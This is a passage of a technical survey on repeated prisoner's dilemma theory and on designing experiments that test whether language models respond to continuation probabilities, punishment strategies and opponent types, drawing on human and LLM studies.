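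Players who want to avoid a long punishment might look for one that is more severe while it lasts. Abreu (1988), in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*, worked out how severe such a punishment can be. For equilibria in which players do not randomise, he proved that a simple plan can produce any course of play that a subgame-perfect equilibrium can. The plan consists of one path to follow from the start and one punishment path for each player, so two players need three paths. A player faces the same punishment after any deviation, large or small. If that player deviates again during their own punishment, it restarts from the beginning.

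*Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) applies the same structure to colluding algorithms. It proves that an algorithm that has deviated does best by following its own punishment path, given how the others will respond.

In the prisoner's dilemma, Abreu's theorem does not lower the threshold, because grim trigger is already as severe as a punishment can be. But it does allow punishments in which the offender and the victim fare very differently. Contrite tit-for-tat uses such a punishment and restarts it if the offender defects again instead of accepting it.

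### Talking one's way out of the punishment

Grim trigger hurts the player who imposes it as much as the player who defected. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, argue that players who can talk would not carry out the punishment. One would propose overlooking the defection, and the other would have good reason to agree. But if both foresee that agreement, the threat no longer deters defection, and the cooperation that depended on it collapses too.

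Subgame perfection misses the problem because it rules out only gains that one player could make by changing course alone. Farrell and Maskin therefore call a subgame-perfect equilibrium weakly renegotiation-proof if the play it prescribes after one history is never better for both players than the play it prescribes after another. Grim trigger fails this condition because both players prefer the cooperation it prescribes as long as no one has defected to the permanent punishment it prescribes after a defection.

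Their solution for the prisoner's dilemma is to make the offender cooperate while the victim defects. The victim then earns 5 points a round, more than from mutual cooperation, and has no reason to end the punishment early. How long the punishment must last depends on δ. At δ = 0.6, cooperating throughout is worth 7.5 points. If the punishment lasts only one round, defecting is worth 7.7, so the threat doesn't deter it. If it lasts two rounds, defecting is worth only 6.62, and the offender still does slightly better by accepting the punishment than by refusing it.

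*Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (van Damme, 1986) showed that, if players are patient enough, requiring equilibria to be renegotiation-proof rules out no outcome that subgame perfection allows in this game. Early drafts of Farrell and Maskin's work had claimed that it ruled out cooperation. Their published reply, in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium* (Farrell and Maskin, 1989), accepted the correction and added that mutual cooperation survives at the same values of δ as before. The threshold of 0.5 therefore still holds when players can renegotiate, although grim trigger is not renegotiation-proof. *A Note on "Renegotiation in Repeated Games"* (Günther, 2017) found and repaired a faulty step in the proof of Farrell and Maskin's main theorem without changing the sufficient conditions.

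Other theorists question the condition itself. Ray (2006) observes in his lecture notes, *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, that permanent mutual defection also meets it, because an equilibrium that prescribes the same play after every history gives the players nothing better to switch to. The condition therefore gives no reason to expect cooperation. Farrell and Maskin also describe two replies that let an original agreement stay in force. In DeMarzo's, any player can insist at any time on returning to that agreement. In Asheim's, a player who agreed to forget a defection could cheat on the new deal and then invoke the old agreement, under which that breach would go unpunished. Fear of this can stop the players from renegotiating.

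Evidence from people suggests that talk does less harm than the objection implies. Cooper and Kühn (2014), in *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion*, ran an experimental game in which cooperation required a shared understanding that cheating would be punished. Credible threats made before play were the most effective messages, and the chance to renegotiate helped collusion, contrary to some theoretical predictions. Language models may not behave the same way, which matters for any test in which they can exchange messages, such as the repeated game that Pechon-Elkins and Chun audited. In such a test, a model that talks its partner out of a permanent punishment may be looking further ahead than one that carries it out.

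### Matching δ to the punishment

To judge whether cooperation between two copies of a model is rational, a tester needs to know both δ and how the model responds to a defection. At δ = 0.6, cooperation is a best reply if the copies punish permanently or for three rounds, but not if they punish for two rounds, play tit-for-tat or use win-stay, lose-shift, because either copy would then gain by defecting. At δ = 0.7, cooperation is also a best reply under two-round punishment and tit-for-tat. Unbroken cooperation looks the same under all of these strategies, so the tester cannot use it to tell which one the model is playing.

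The size of the error matters too. Cooperating against win-stay, lose-shift is a mistake at every δ below 1, but at δ = 0.9 it earns only about 1 point less than the roughly 31 points from constant defection. The mistake is much clearer at δ = 0.6, where constant defection earns 8.75 points and cooperation earns 7.5.

The same ambiguity affects games in which the model has to guess δ. Pechon-Elkins and Chun note that conditional cooperation in their game could be equilibrium play if the models thought further rounds were likely enough. If the chance of another round is constant, the model must put it at 0.5 or higher if it expects grim trigger, at 2/3 or higher if it expects tit-for-tat, and at 1 if it expects win-stay, lose-shift.

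## Choosing the payoffs, the continuation probability and the ending

If the prompt states δ, the experimenter doesn't have to guess what value the model assumed. The experimenter still has to choose payoffs and a value of δ for which a model that weighs later rounds would play differently from one that doesn't, and an ending that creates the intended incentives.

### Values of δ on both sides of the threshold

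With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the best reply to a known grim-trigger opponent changes only when the continuation probability δ crosses 0.5. A model that cooperates at both 0.6 and 0.9 may have compared the expected total payoffs, or it may cooperate whatever δ is, so a test needs values of δ both below and above 0.5.

Continuation probabilities close to 0.5 are a poor choice because cooperating and defecting pay almost the same there. At 0.55, cooperating throughout is worth 6.67 points and defecting 6.22, so a small arithmetic error could reverse the order. By contrast, defecting is ahead by 1.33 points at 0.25, and cooperating is ahead by 16 points at 0.9. Players may also doubt the probability they are told. In *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, a survey of experiments with people, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) note that a server crash could end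 a game early. They therefore trust comparisons between treatments more than analyses that depend on the exact value of δ.

An experimenter can also hold δ fixed and move the threshold by changing the payoffs. Dal Bó (2005), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, varied both δ and the payoffs in an experiment with 390 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. Some played a game with payoffs of 100, 65, 35 and 10, and others played one with payoffs of 100, 75, 45 and 10. The grim-trigger threshold is 35/65, or 0.54, in the first game and 25/55, or 0.45, in the second. At δ = 0.5, steady mutual cooperation can therefore be an equilibrium in the second game but not in the first.

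| | Payoffs 100, 65, 35, 10 | Payoffs 100, 75, 45, 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Cooperation at δ = 0 | 13.4% | 7.3% |
| Cooperation at δ = 0.5 | 17.5% | 31.6% |
| Cooperation at δ = 0.75 | 35.9% | 38.7% |

In each game, the larger rise came in the step that crossed that game's threshold. Raising the continuation probability from 0 to 0.5 added 24 percentage points in the second game but only 4 in the first, where both values lie below the threshold. An experimenter who had used only the first game and only those two values might have concluded that people hardly care about the future.

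Multiplying every payoff by ten, or adding the same number to each, leaves the thresholds unchanged and should not affect play. A model that plays differently after either change is responding to something other than the incentives. In an experiment by Kagel and Schley, which the survey describes, people cooperated equally often whether they saw the payoffs in cents or in dollars.

The instructions also have to give the player the right goal. Roth and Murnighan introduced random endings to the laboratory in 1978, with a programmed opponent that played either tit-for-tat or grim trigger. Cooperation in the first round rose only from 19% at δ = 0.105 to 36% at δ = 0.895. But they gave a prize to the best player instead of paying participants in proportion to their points. As Dal Bó observes, this turned the game into one where a player can gain only at another's expense.

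The same mistake is easy to make in a prompt. If a model tries to outscore its opponent, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are equally good, because both give the two players the same payoff. Defecting then never puts the model at a disadvantage later, and it is the best move at every δ. The model's stated goal should therefore be to maximise its own total payoff, with no mention of winning.

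### Doubt about the opponent

The threshold of 0.5 assumes that the player knows the opponent will use grim trigger. In self-play, or against an opponent the prompt doesn't describe, a player who cooperates in the first round risks getting S if the opponent defects.

To measure that risk, suppose each player chooses only between grim trigger and always defect. The table gives the expected totals at δ = 0.75.

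| | Opponent plays grim trigger | Opponent always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Play grim trigger** | R/(1 − δ) = 12 | S + δP/(1 − δ) = 3 |
| **Always defect** | T + δP/(1 − δ) = 8 | P/(1 − δ) = 4 |

Playing grim trigger earns 4 points more than always defecting if the opponent plays grim trigger, and 1 point less if the opponent always defects. Let p be the probability that the opponent plays grim trigger. The two strategies do equally well when 4p = 1 − p, so the break-even belief, called p\*, is 0.2. A player should play grim trigger if they think p is above 0.2 and always defect if they think it is lower.

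The cost of wrongly trusting a defector is always P − S, because after the first round both strategies defect. The gain from trusting a grim-trigger opponent is R − P in every later round, minus the T − R that an immediate defection would have earned:

G = (R − P)δ/(1 − δ) − (T − R).

Setting pG equal to (1 − p)(P − S) gives

p\* = (P − S)/(P − S + G).

At δ = 0.6, G is 1 point, the same as the loss, so p\* is 0.5. At δ = 0.9, G is 16 and p\* falls to about 0.06. At δ = 0.5, G is zero and p\* is 1, so even a player who is certain of facing grim trigger gains nothing by cooperating.

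Game theorists call a strategy risk dominant if it is the best reply to an opponent who is equally likely to play either of the two. Grim trigger meets this condition when p\* is at most one half, or in other words when G is at least P − S. Multiplying that inequality by 1 − δ and collecting terms gives

δ ≥ (T + P − S − R)/(T − S),

which is 3/5 for the usual payoffs. Between 0.5 and 0.6, cooperation is therefore an equilibrium but a risky one, since it pays only for a player who thinks the opponent is more likely than not to cooperate.

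Unlike the grim-trigger threshold, this formula depends on the payoff S, so an experimenter can lower S and compare how a model responds when its opponent is unknown and when it knows the opponent plays grim trigger. Lowering S from 0 to −10 raises p\* at δ = 0.75 from 0.2 to 0.73, and raises the risk-dominance threshold from 0.6 to 0.87. This gives a model good reason to be more cautious with an unknown opponent. If the lower S also makes it defect against an opponent it knows plays grim trigger, it has not worked out its best reply.

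Replacing grim trigger with tit-for-tat leaves p\* unchanged, because the two strategies play identically against themselves and against always defect. Other replacements would change it. For example, always defecting beats cooperating against win-stay, lose-shift at every δ below 1, so cooperation would not be the better choice however likely a player thought it was that the opponent used that strategy. p\* therefore measures how much trust cooperation requires in a simplified game, and the full game contains many more strategies.

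It predicts people's behavior better than the equilibrium threshold does. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2011), 266 students at New York University each played between 23 and 77 repeated games, with a new random pairing after every game. T was 50, P was 25 and S was 12. R and δ varied between groups but stayed fixed within a session. The last two columns of the table give cooperation in the opening round.

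| R | δ | Equilibrium threshold | Risk-dominance threshold | p\* | First game | All games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.82 | None | 34.1% | 9.8% |
| 40 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 54.0% | 18.7% |
| 48 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 56.5% | 39.0% |
| 32 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 34.1% | 25.6% |
| 40 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.27 | 36.8% | 61.1% |
| 48 | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 56.8% | 85.1% |

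Across all games, cooperation was rare when it was not an equilibrium and became more common as p\* fell, with one small exception. In the two groups where cooperation was not risk dominant, even though it was an equilibrium, it declined with experience, from 31% in the earliest games to 22% much later. Where it was risk dominant, it rose from 47% to 71% over the same period, although it fell in some sessions.

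In the column for the first game, however, raising δ from 0.5 to 0.75 made no real difference when R was 32 or 48, and cooperation was lower at the higher δ when R was 40. People learned to respond to δ as they played more games. Dal Bó and Fréchette found the same in their survey, which pools 157,170 choices by 2,415 people in 15 studies. For one set of payoffs, they estimate that raising δ from 0.105 to 0.895 adds about 13 percentage points to cooperation in the opening round of a person's first game, 39 in the seventh game and 61 in the fifteenth.

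A model that starts each game in a new conversation resembles a beginner, so a weak response to δ would not show that it falls short of people. Comparing it with experienced players is fair only if it has also had a chance to learn. Playing several games in one conversation would give it that chance, but earlier games affect later ones. In the pooled data, people were 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate if their last partner had opened with cooperation, and 6 points more likely if their last game had run for fifteen rounds instead of five. Using the same randomly drawn game lengths for every model would keep chance differences in length from looking like differences between models.

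Dal Bó and Fréchette also published an experiment in 2019 in which people wrote down complete strategies. With R at 32, 53% chose always defect at δ = 0.5, 47% at δ = 0.75 and only 14% at δ = 0.9, according to their survey. The share fell only slightly when δ crossed the equilibrium threshold of 0.72, and fell sharply only after δ had also crossed the risk-dominance threshold of 0.82. If the model doesn't know its opponent, the test's high value of δ should therefore be well above the risk-dominance threshold. With the usual payoffs and δ = 0.55, a cautious model may defect even if it understands the game perfectly.

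People may respond sensibly to δ without reasoning about the future. Schaefer simulated simple learning programs that estimate the value of each move by trial and error and remember only the last round. Their cooperation rates correlated with people's at above 0.8 across similar games. A language model in a fresh conversation has no record of past games to learn from, so trial and error during the test cannot explain a response to δ, although the model might still be recalling the formula.

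If the model doesn't know its opponent, the experimenter can ask what it expects the opponent to do. Gill and Rosokha (2024), in *Beliefs, Learning, and Personality in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that people's beliefs about others' strategies strongly predict whether they cooperate, and that most people choose strategies that do well given those beliefs. Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel (2024), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, asked people in each round how likely their partner was to cooperate. In the first round of a game with a random ending, 94% of those who put the chance above one half cooperated, compared with 39% of those who put it below.

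The question may influence play, so Aoyagi and colleagues introduced it only after four games and had participants answer it after choosing their move. They found no sign that it changed behavior. With a language model, the experimenter can avoid the problem by copying the conversation and asking the question only in the copy.

Even people who know their opponent's strategy may not choose the best reply to it. Aoyagi and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Duffy and colleagues in which participants knew they were playing robots programmed with grim trigger but still failed to choose the best reply. A model that makes mistakes in the same test is therefore not necessarily doing worse than a person would.

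### How the game ends

With a stated random ending, the thresholds apply in every round, but games are usually very short when δ is low. At δ = 0.25, only one game in four reaches a second round and one in 64 reaches a fourth, so the experimenter has little chance to see how a model responds to a defection.

Raising δ also makes games longer, from an average of two rounds at 0.5 to four at 0.75. A player who cooperates more in longer games would appear to respond to δ even without thinking about retaliation. The matched finite game separates the two explanations. It lasts as many rounds as the indefinite game does on average, but the players know which round is the last, so backward induction predicts constant defection.

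Dal Bó used this control. In half the sessions, a participant rolled a four-sided die after each round to decide whether the game continued. In the other half, games lasted exactly one, two or four rounds. No two people played each other twice, and the pairing ensured that nobody's behavior could affect how their later partners played. The table gives the percentage of people who cooperated in each round, excluding the first three games, when they were still learning.

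| Round | δ = 0.75 | Exactly four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.2% | 34.6% |
| 2 | 40.8% | 21.6% |
| 3 | 38.8% | 19.0% |
| 4 | 34.6% | 10.6% |

The first round gives the fairest comparison because both groups then expected four rounds in total, so the expected length cannot explain the 12-point difference there. By the fourth round, players in the random game still expected three more. Players in the fixed-length game had none left, and their cooperation had dropped to about the 10% that Dal Bó found in single-round games.

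This reading depends on people understanding the die. If they overestimated how long the random game would last, length could still explain the difference. Dal Bó tested this in an additional experiment, and 92.7% of people estimated the expected length correctly or too low. Researchers could check a model just as simply by asking how many rounds it expects.

With some payoffs, people can open similarly whether a game's length is fixed or random. Aoyagi and colleagues compared games of exactly eight rounds with games at δ = 7/8, which last eight rounds on average. They chose payoffs of 63, 51, 39 and 22 because earlier results suggested that people would open cooperatively in both, and about 80% did. By round eight, cooperation had fallen below 20% in the fixed game but remained high in the random one.

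Players' beliefs also differed between the two games, even after identical histories. After seven rounds of mutual cooperation, they put the chance that their partner would cooperate in round eight below 60% in the fixed game and above 95% in the random one. Someone who only copied the last move, or expected the partner to keep doing the same thing, would have treated the two games alike. Comparing the games in the same late round after the same history is therefore a stronger test of foresight than comparing opening moves. It also works when a small doubt about the opponent makes early cooperation in the fixed game reasonable.

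Some experimenters guarantee a number of rounds before random stopping begins, so that every game is long enough to study. Palfrey and Rosenthal ran a game in which people contributed to a shared good for at least 20 rounds, with a 0.9 chance of continuing after that. If all the guaranteed rounds count towards the score, the incentives change. Against grim trigger, in a game with eight guaranteed rounds and δ = 0.25 afterwards, a player does best to cooperate for seven rounds and defect in the eighth. This earns 26.3 points, compared with 12.3 for defecting at once. The best reply in the first seven rounds would be the same at δ = 0.9, so the model's choices in those rounds could not show whether it had taken δ into account.

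Aoyagi and colleagues avoided this by hiding the random draws. Participants always played eight rounds and learned only afterward whether the game had already ended, and in which round. Rounds after the hidden ending don't count. A move matters only if the game is still running, and then the next round counts with probability δ, as under ordinary random stopping. The experimenter gets eight rounds of play even at δ = 0.25, where the best reply to grim trigger is to defect from the start. The prompt has to make the rule very clear, because a model that doesn't apply it would be playing an ordinary eight-round game.

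Fréchette and Yuksel compared several such methods in experiments with people. Dal Bó and Fréchette report that, under every method tested, people cooperated more when cooperation could be an equilibrium than when it could not, and that the difference was largest with ordinary random stopping. Cooperation rates from experiments with different endings are therefore not strictly comparable, although the direction of the effect appears robust.

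A prompt that does not mention the ending at all, like the one that Pechon-Elkins and Chun audited, permits the fewest conclusions.

### Six language models in Dal Bó's experiment

*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) gave Dal Bó's instructions to six language models. It used only the payoffs 100, 65, 35 and 10, for which the equilibrium threshold is 0.54 and the risk-dominance threshold is 0.67. Its δ values of 0 and 0.5 are below both thresholds, while 0.75, where p\* is 0.31, is above both.

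The prompt presented each model as a UCLA undergraduate in a paid study, described the four-sided die and labeled the moves with neutral letters. Each model had to give a reason before each choice. Every session had 24 players, four copies of each model, so most pairings were between different models. The table shows each model's cooperation rate, as a percentage of its choices over all rounds. The last row gives the human rates that Zheng and colleagues used for comparison.

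| | One round | δ = 0 | Two rounds | δ = 0.5 | Four rounds | δ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 21.9 | 31.2 | 37.5 | 48.4 | 46.9 | 36.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12.5 | 3.1 | 25.0 | 22.7 | 21.1 | 13.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37.5 | 100.0 | 25.0 | 100.0 | 30.5 | 98.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25.0 | 62.5 | 37.5 | 65.2 | 40.6 | 65.9 |
| o1 | 0.0 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 9.0 | 3.1 | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
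| All six models | 16.15 | 33.33 | 21.35 | 38.37 | 23.96 | 37.83 |
| People | 10.34 | 9.17 | 10.11 | 27.41 | 21.43 | 37.64 |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models respond to whether future rounds are possible but not to how likely they are. People cooperated 10 points more at δ = 0.75 than at 0.5, while the models' average cooperation fell slightly. δ crosses both thresholds between these two values, yet five models cooperated less and Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated only 0.7 points more.

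The human figures combine both of Dal Bó's sets of payoffs, while the models played with only one. With that set alone, people cooperated 18 points more at δ = 0.75 than at 0.5, which makes the models look even less responsive. But the human figures leave out the first three games at each δ, and the models played only four. In Dal Bó's results for the first four games, which again combine both sets of payoffs, people barely responded to the change either, with a simple average of 31% cooperation at δ = 0.5 and 32% at 0.75.

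A game with δ = 0 always ends after the first round, so it is the same game as one described as a single round. People cooperated at similar rates in the two versions, 9% in the single-round game and 10% with δ = 0. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's cooperation rate rose from 37.5% in the single-round game to 100% with δ = 0, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rose from 25% to 62.5%. Each model's rates are based on only 32 choices per version, but the gaps are too large to attribute to chance. Zheng and colleagues suggest that wording about the future may encourage models to cooperate even when the game has no future.

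In one-round games (δ = 0), where no later round existed, the models still cooperated 17 points more with a random ending than with a fixed one, while people showed no gap. At an expected length of four rounds, the gap was 14 points for the models and 16 for people, so without the one-round games the two groups would have looked almost equally sensitive to the future. A test that compares random and fixed endings should therefore include δ = 0, worded like the other random endings, and count only the part of the gap that exceeds the gap at δ = 0.

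Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results also show why a cooperation rate near 100% is not evidence of a punishment strategy. At δ = 0.75, half the players in each session were copies of DeepSeek-V3, o1 or DeepSeek-R1, which cooperated less than 14% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet must often have met defection, and a grim-trigger or tit-for-tat player would have defected in response. Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead cooperated 98.7% of the time, which is close to the rate of a player that always cooperates. It did not cooperate in every type of game, however, since it defected in most rounds of the games with fixed endings.

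The near-constant defection of o1 and DeepSeek-R1 is harder to judge. Defection is an equilibrium at every δ and the best reply to a partner who cooperates unconditionally, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet seems to have done. At δ = 0.75 it would have been a mistake only if more than about 31% of their partners had punished defection, so we can't tell from overall cooperation rates whether it was one. Testing the same models against a known grim-trigger opponent would have shown whether they defect when defection is a mistake.

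All six models date from 2024 or early 2025, so newer ones may behave differently. Pal and colleagues have since tested five models across a range of stopping probabilities, and *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* varied the stopping probability between tournaments. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, tests a newer model, Qwen 3.5-27B, in five repeated games against copies of itself. Kang's theory predicts that a player who forecasts only the opponent's next move and responds only to that will generally fail to sustain cooperation that depends on later rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, such a player should defect at both δ = 0.25 and δ = 0.9.

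## Choosing the opponent

Stating δ tells the model how likely later rounds are, but the best move also depends on how the opponent will respond. The experimenter can tell the model the opponent's rule, let the model work it out, or pair the model with another language model whose rule nobody knows.

### An opponent whose rule the model knows

The cleanest test uses a scripted grim-trigger opponent and a prompt that fully states the opponent's rule. The probes below are based on the theory. No published study appears to have tried them on a language model in this form, although one experiment with people was similar.

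The simplest test, described earlier, changes only δ. With the usual payoffs, the model should cooperate when δ is above 0.5 and defect when it is below.

Another probe replaces the random ending with a known last round. The model should cooperate until that round and defect in it, and it loses 2 points for each round earlier that it first defects. A scripted grim-trigger opponent never defects first, so backward induction does not apply. A model that has only memorised the textbook result for games of known length will get this wrong.

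A third probe starts after the model itself has defected. The experimenter can write the defection into the history or tell the model that an error changed its move. If δ is 0.75, defecting from then on against grim trigger is worth 4 points, while cooperating once and then defecting is worth 3. Against tit-for-tat, returning to cooperation is worth 9 points and continuing to defect is worth 4.

Both opponents are about to defect, so in the current round of either game the model gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. The games also have the same history and differ only in the stated rule, which affects only later rounds. A model that considers only the current round will defect against both opponents, and a model that always tries to make amends will cooperate with both.

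A known tit-for-tat opponent also makes the simplest probe harder, because the best reply changes twice as δ rises. The model should defect throughout when δ is below 1/4, alternate between defecting and cooperating (starting with defection) when δ is between 1/4 and 2/3, and cooperate throughout when δ is above 2/3. Popular accounts of tit-for-tat recommend cooperating with it, so alternation at δ = 0.5 is unlikely to come from recalled advice.

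| Known opponent | Situation | Best reply | Worth | Alternative | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | δ = 0.75, no defection yet | Cooperate throughout | 12 | Defect throughout | 8 |
| Grim trigger | δ = 0.25, no defection yet | Defect throughout | 5.33 | Cooperate throughout | 4 |
| Grim trigger | Exactly ten rounds | Defect only in the tenth | 32 | Cooperate throughout | 30 |
| Grim trigger | δ = 0.75, model has just defected | Keep defecting | 4 | Cooperate once, then defect | 3 |
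| Tit-for-tat | δ = 0.75, model has just defected | Return to cooperation | 9 | Keep defecting | 4 |
| Tit-for-tat | δ = 0.5, no defection yet | Alternate, defecting first | 6.67 | Cooperate throughout | 6 |

### People against a known grim trigger

Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, put people in almost this position. Participants played a series of games against a computer, knowing δ and that the computer would play grim trigger. The payoffs were 120, 75, 30 and 15, which also give a threshold of 0.5 for δ. Nobody else gained or lost from a participant's choices, so kindness towards the opponent is an unlikely motive for cooperating. Telling a model in the prompt that its opponent is a program can remove some of the same doubt about its motives.

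There were two groups of students, one of which played at higher values of δ, and a group of online workers.

| | Students | Online workers | Students, higher δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-round cooperation at δ = 0.1 | 10% | 26% | 15% |
| First-round cooperation at a high δ | 76% (δ = 0.7) | 74% (δ = 0.7) | 78% (δ = 0.85) |
| Cooperated at least once after triggering punishment | 52% | 54% | 40% |
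| Made the best choice every time | 2% | 1% | 3% |

People clearly responded to δ, and the first group of students did so much more strongly than people usually do when they play each other. Knowing the opponent's rule seems to have helped. Yet about half of the participants cooperated at least once with an opponent they knew would never cooperate again, and between 24% and 34% of each group made this mistake in at least three games.

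Participants also often cooperated at the start of a game and then defected in a later round. Duffy and colleagues interpret this as gambling on the end of the game, and found that it became more common with experience. It is a mistake here because δ is the same in every round. The same defection could have been sensible in a game between two people, if the player feared that their partner was about to defect.

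Only 3% to 8% of each group followed the theory at least 95% of the time, so a model that did the same would match the best human players.

### An opponent whose rule the model has to discover

If the prompt doesn't disclose the opponent's strategy, the test also measures whether the model can identify it. Grim trigger, tit-for-tat and always cooperate all play the same moves until the model defects. The model can learn more by defecting, but a grim trigger opponent will then defect in every remaining round.

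Whether defecting is worthwhile depends on the probability the model assigns to each type of opponent. Suppose that δ is 0.9 and the opponent either always cooperates or plays grim trigger. Cooperating throughout earns 30 points in both cases. Defecting throughout earns 50 against an unconditional cooperator and 14 against grim trigger, so it has the higher expected score only if the chance of an unconditional cooperator is above 16/36, or about 44%.

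The experiment loses far fewer points if the alternative is tit-for-tat. The model can defect once, cooperate in the next round while it sees whether the opponent retaliates, and then settle on the best reply. This earns 29.3 points against tit-for-tat and 48.2 against an unconditional cooperator. This strategy is better than cooperating throughout if the chance of facing an unconditional cooperator is above about 4%.

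An early defection against an undisclosed opponent is therefore not necessarily a mistake, and neither is returning to cooperation afterwards. Compared with continuing to defect at δ = 0.75, a model that cooperates after its own defection loses 1 point if the opponent plays grim trigger and gains 5 if it plays tit-for-tat. Trying this once is worthwhile if the chance of tit-for-tat is above 1/6. A tit-for-tat player would cooperate in the next round, so if the opponent defects and these are the only two possible strategies, the model should not try again.

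*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) examined how a model forms beliefs about its opponent. A reasoning model with 14 billion parameters, small by current standards, played 50 games against each of five scripted opponents. The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0. The prompt stated a 70% chance of another round but did not name the game or the opponent's rule. At several points in the model's reasoning, the researchers interrupted it with multiple-choice questions about which of the five opponents it faced and what its next move would be. They read its answers from the probabilities it gave to each option.

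| Opponent | Correct identification after reasoning | Probability of the best move before reasoning | Probability of the best move after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 88% | 27% | 83% |
| Always defect | 96% | 34% | 94% |
| Random | 26% | 32% | 87% |
| Grim trigger | 21% | 41% | 88% |
| Tit-for-tat | 51% | 71% | 35% |

Random guessing would identify the opponent 20% of the time, so the model hardly ever recognised grim trigger. Grim trigger is hard to recognise partly because it looks like always defect once someone has triggered it. The prompt showed only the ten most recent rounds, so after ten rounds of mutual defection no player could have told the two apart.

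A model can ruin cooperation with grim trigger early and still score well on how often it plays the best move, because its best move after defecting once is to keep defecting. The model's 88% on this measure is therefore weak evidence that it played well, especially since its average probability of defecting was already 63% over the first ten rounds. A better measure would be how often it defects before its opponent does, or how many points it earns compared with steady cooperation.

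The model had a different weakness against tit-for-tat. Its own defections brought retaliation, which it increasingly took as evidence that the opponent always defected, so it kept defecting. Cooperating once would have shown that the opponent was willing to cooperate. In 95% of the rounds where the model reached the wrong answer about tit-for-tat, it had reached the right one earlier in its reasoning. Choosing the wrong plan once loses few points, however. At δ = 0.7, cooperating with tit-for-tat earns 10 points and alternating earns 9.8, though defecting throughout earns only 7.3.

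Every game in fact lasted 30 rounds. With a 70% chance of continuing after each round, only about one game in 31,000 would last that long, so the growing round count gave any model that tracked it good evidence against the stated δ. An experimenter who wants long games at this δ would do better to start many of the model's decisions from prepared histories.

Models may detect an opponent's rule more easily when they don't have to defect to reveal it. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* reports that models responded within a few rounds when an opponent switched strategy mid-game. A player can see such a switch in the opponent's moves, but grim trigger punishes only after a defection, so a player who always cooperates never sees the punishment.

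A scripted opponent can also respond less to the model's moves than its rule suggests. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) uses a different game, in which six players pay into a common fund and risk losing what they have kept if the total falls short. One kind of scripted partner copies the group's average payment. The researchers tried every sequence of moves the model could make, and rounding always brought these partners back to the same payment. The model's best reply to them was therefore the same as its best reply to partners who never adjust. Checking every script this way before the experiment shows whether two opponents call for different play.

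### Seven tournaments with a stated stopping probability

Payne and Alloui-Cros combined hidden rules with a stated δ in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*. They ran seven tournaments in which language models made 31,949 decisions and gave a written reason for each. In six tournaments, one model from Google and one from OpenAI played against ten scripted strategies, including grim trigger. The seventh added a model from Anthropic and kept only two of the scripted strategies. Each tournament had five phases, and after each phase the strategies that had scored well gained copies and the others lost them.

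The prompt gave the models the usual payoffs, the history of the match, the chance that it would stop after each round, and an instruction to maximise their total score. The table shows how often each company's model cooperated.

| Tournament | δ | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic models | 0.9 | 63.1% | 80.9% | |
| Basic models | 0.75 | 47.3% | 80.2% | |
| Advanced models | 0.9 | 85.2% | 87.6% | |
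| Advanced models | 0.75 | 76.8% | 87.1% | |
| Advanced models | 0.25 | 2.2% | 95.7% | |
| Advanced models, with a random player added in each phase | 0.9 | 84.4% | 87.3% | |
| Three language models | 0.9 | 92.5% | 95.7% | 95.8% |

The advanced models were Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini. Grim trigger and tit-for-tat can both deter defection when δ is 0.9 or 0.75, but not when it is 0.25. Gemini's cooperation collapsed when δ fell below the threshold for deterrence, as the theory predicts for a player facing those strategies. GPT-4o mini's cooperation rose instead.

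Retaliation can't explain the collapse in Gemini's cooperation at δ = 0.25. Matches there last 1.33 rounds on average, so about three-quarters of all moves are opening moves, made before the opponent has acted. Gemini must have defected on almost all of them. The rates at δ = 0.9 are harder to interpret because only about one move in ten is an opening move, and later moves depend partly on what the opponents did.

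In the tournament at δ = 0.25, Gemini grew from 2 of the 24 players to 16, and GPT-4o mini had disappeared by the third phase. But Gemini's average score was only slightly higher, at 2.21 points a move against 2.17 for GPT-4o mini. The selection rule amplified small differences in score, so a model's final share of the population is a poor measure of how many points its mistakes lost.

Gemini did less well against grim trigger at δ = 0.9, where it should have cooperated throughout had it known the rule.

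| | Matches | Gemini's cooperation | Gemini's average points per match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 34 | 67.8% | 24.55 |
| Advanced model | 20 | 70.1% | 21.90 |

Grim trigger never defects first, so Gemini must have started every breakdown of cooperation in these matches. The advanced Gemini model cooperated 15 percentage points less often against grim trigger than it did across the whole tournament. But its cooperation rate doesn't show how often it defected first, because after a single early defection its best move is to keep defecting for the rest of the match.

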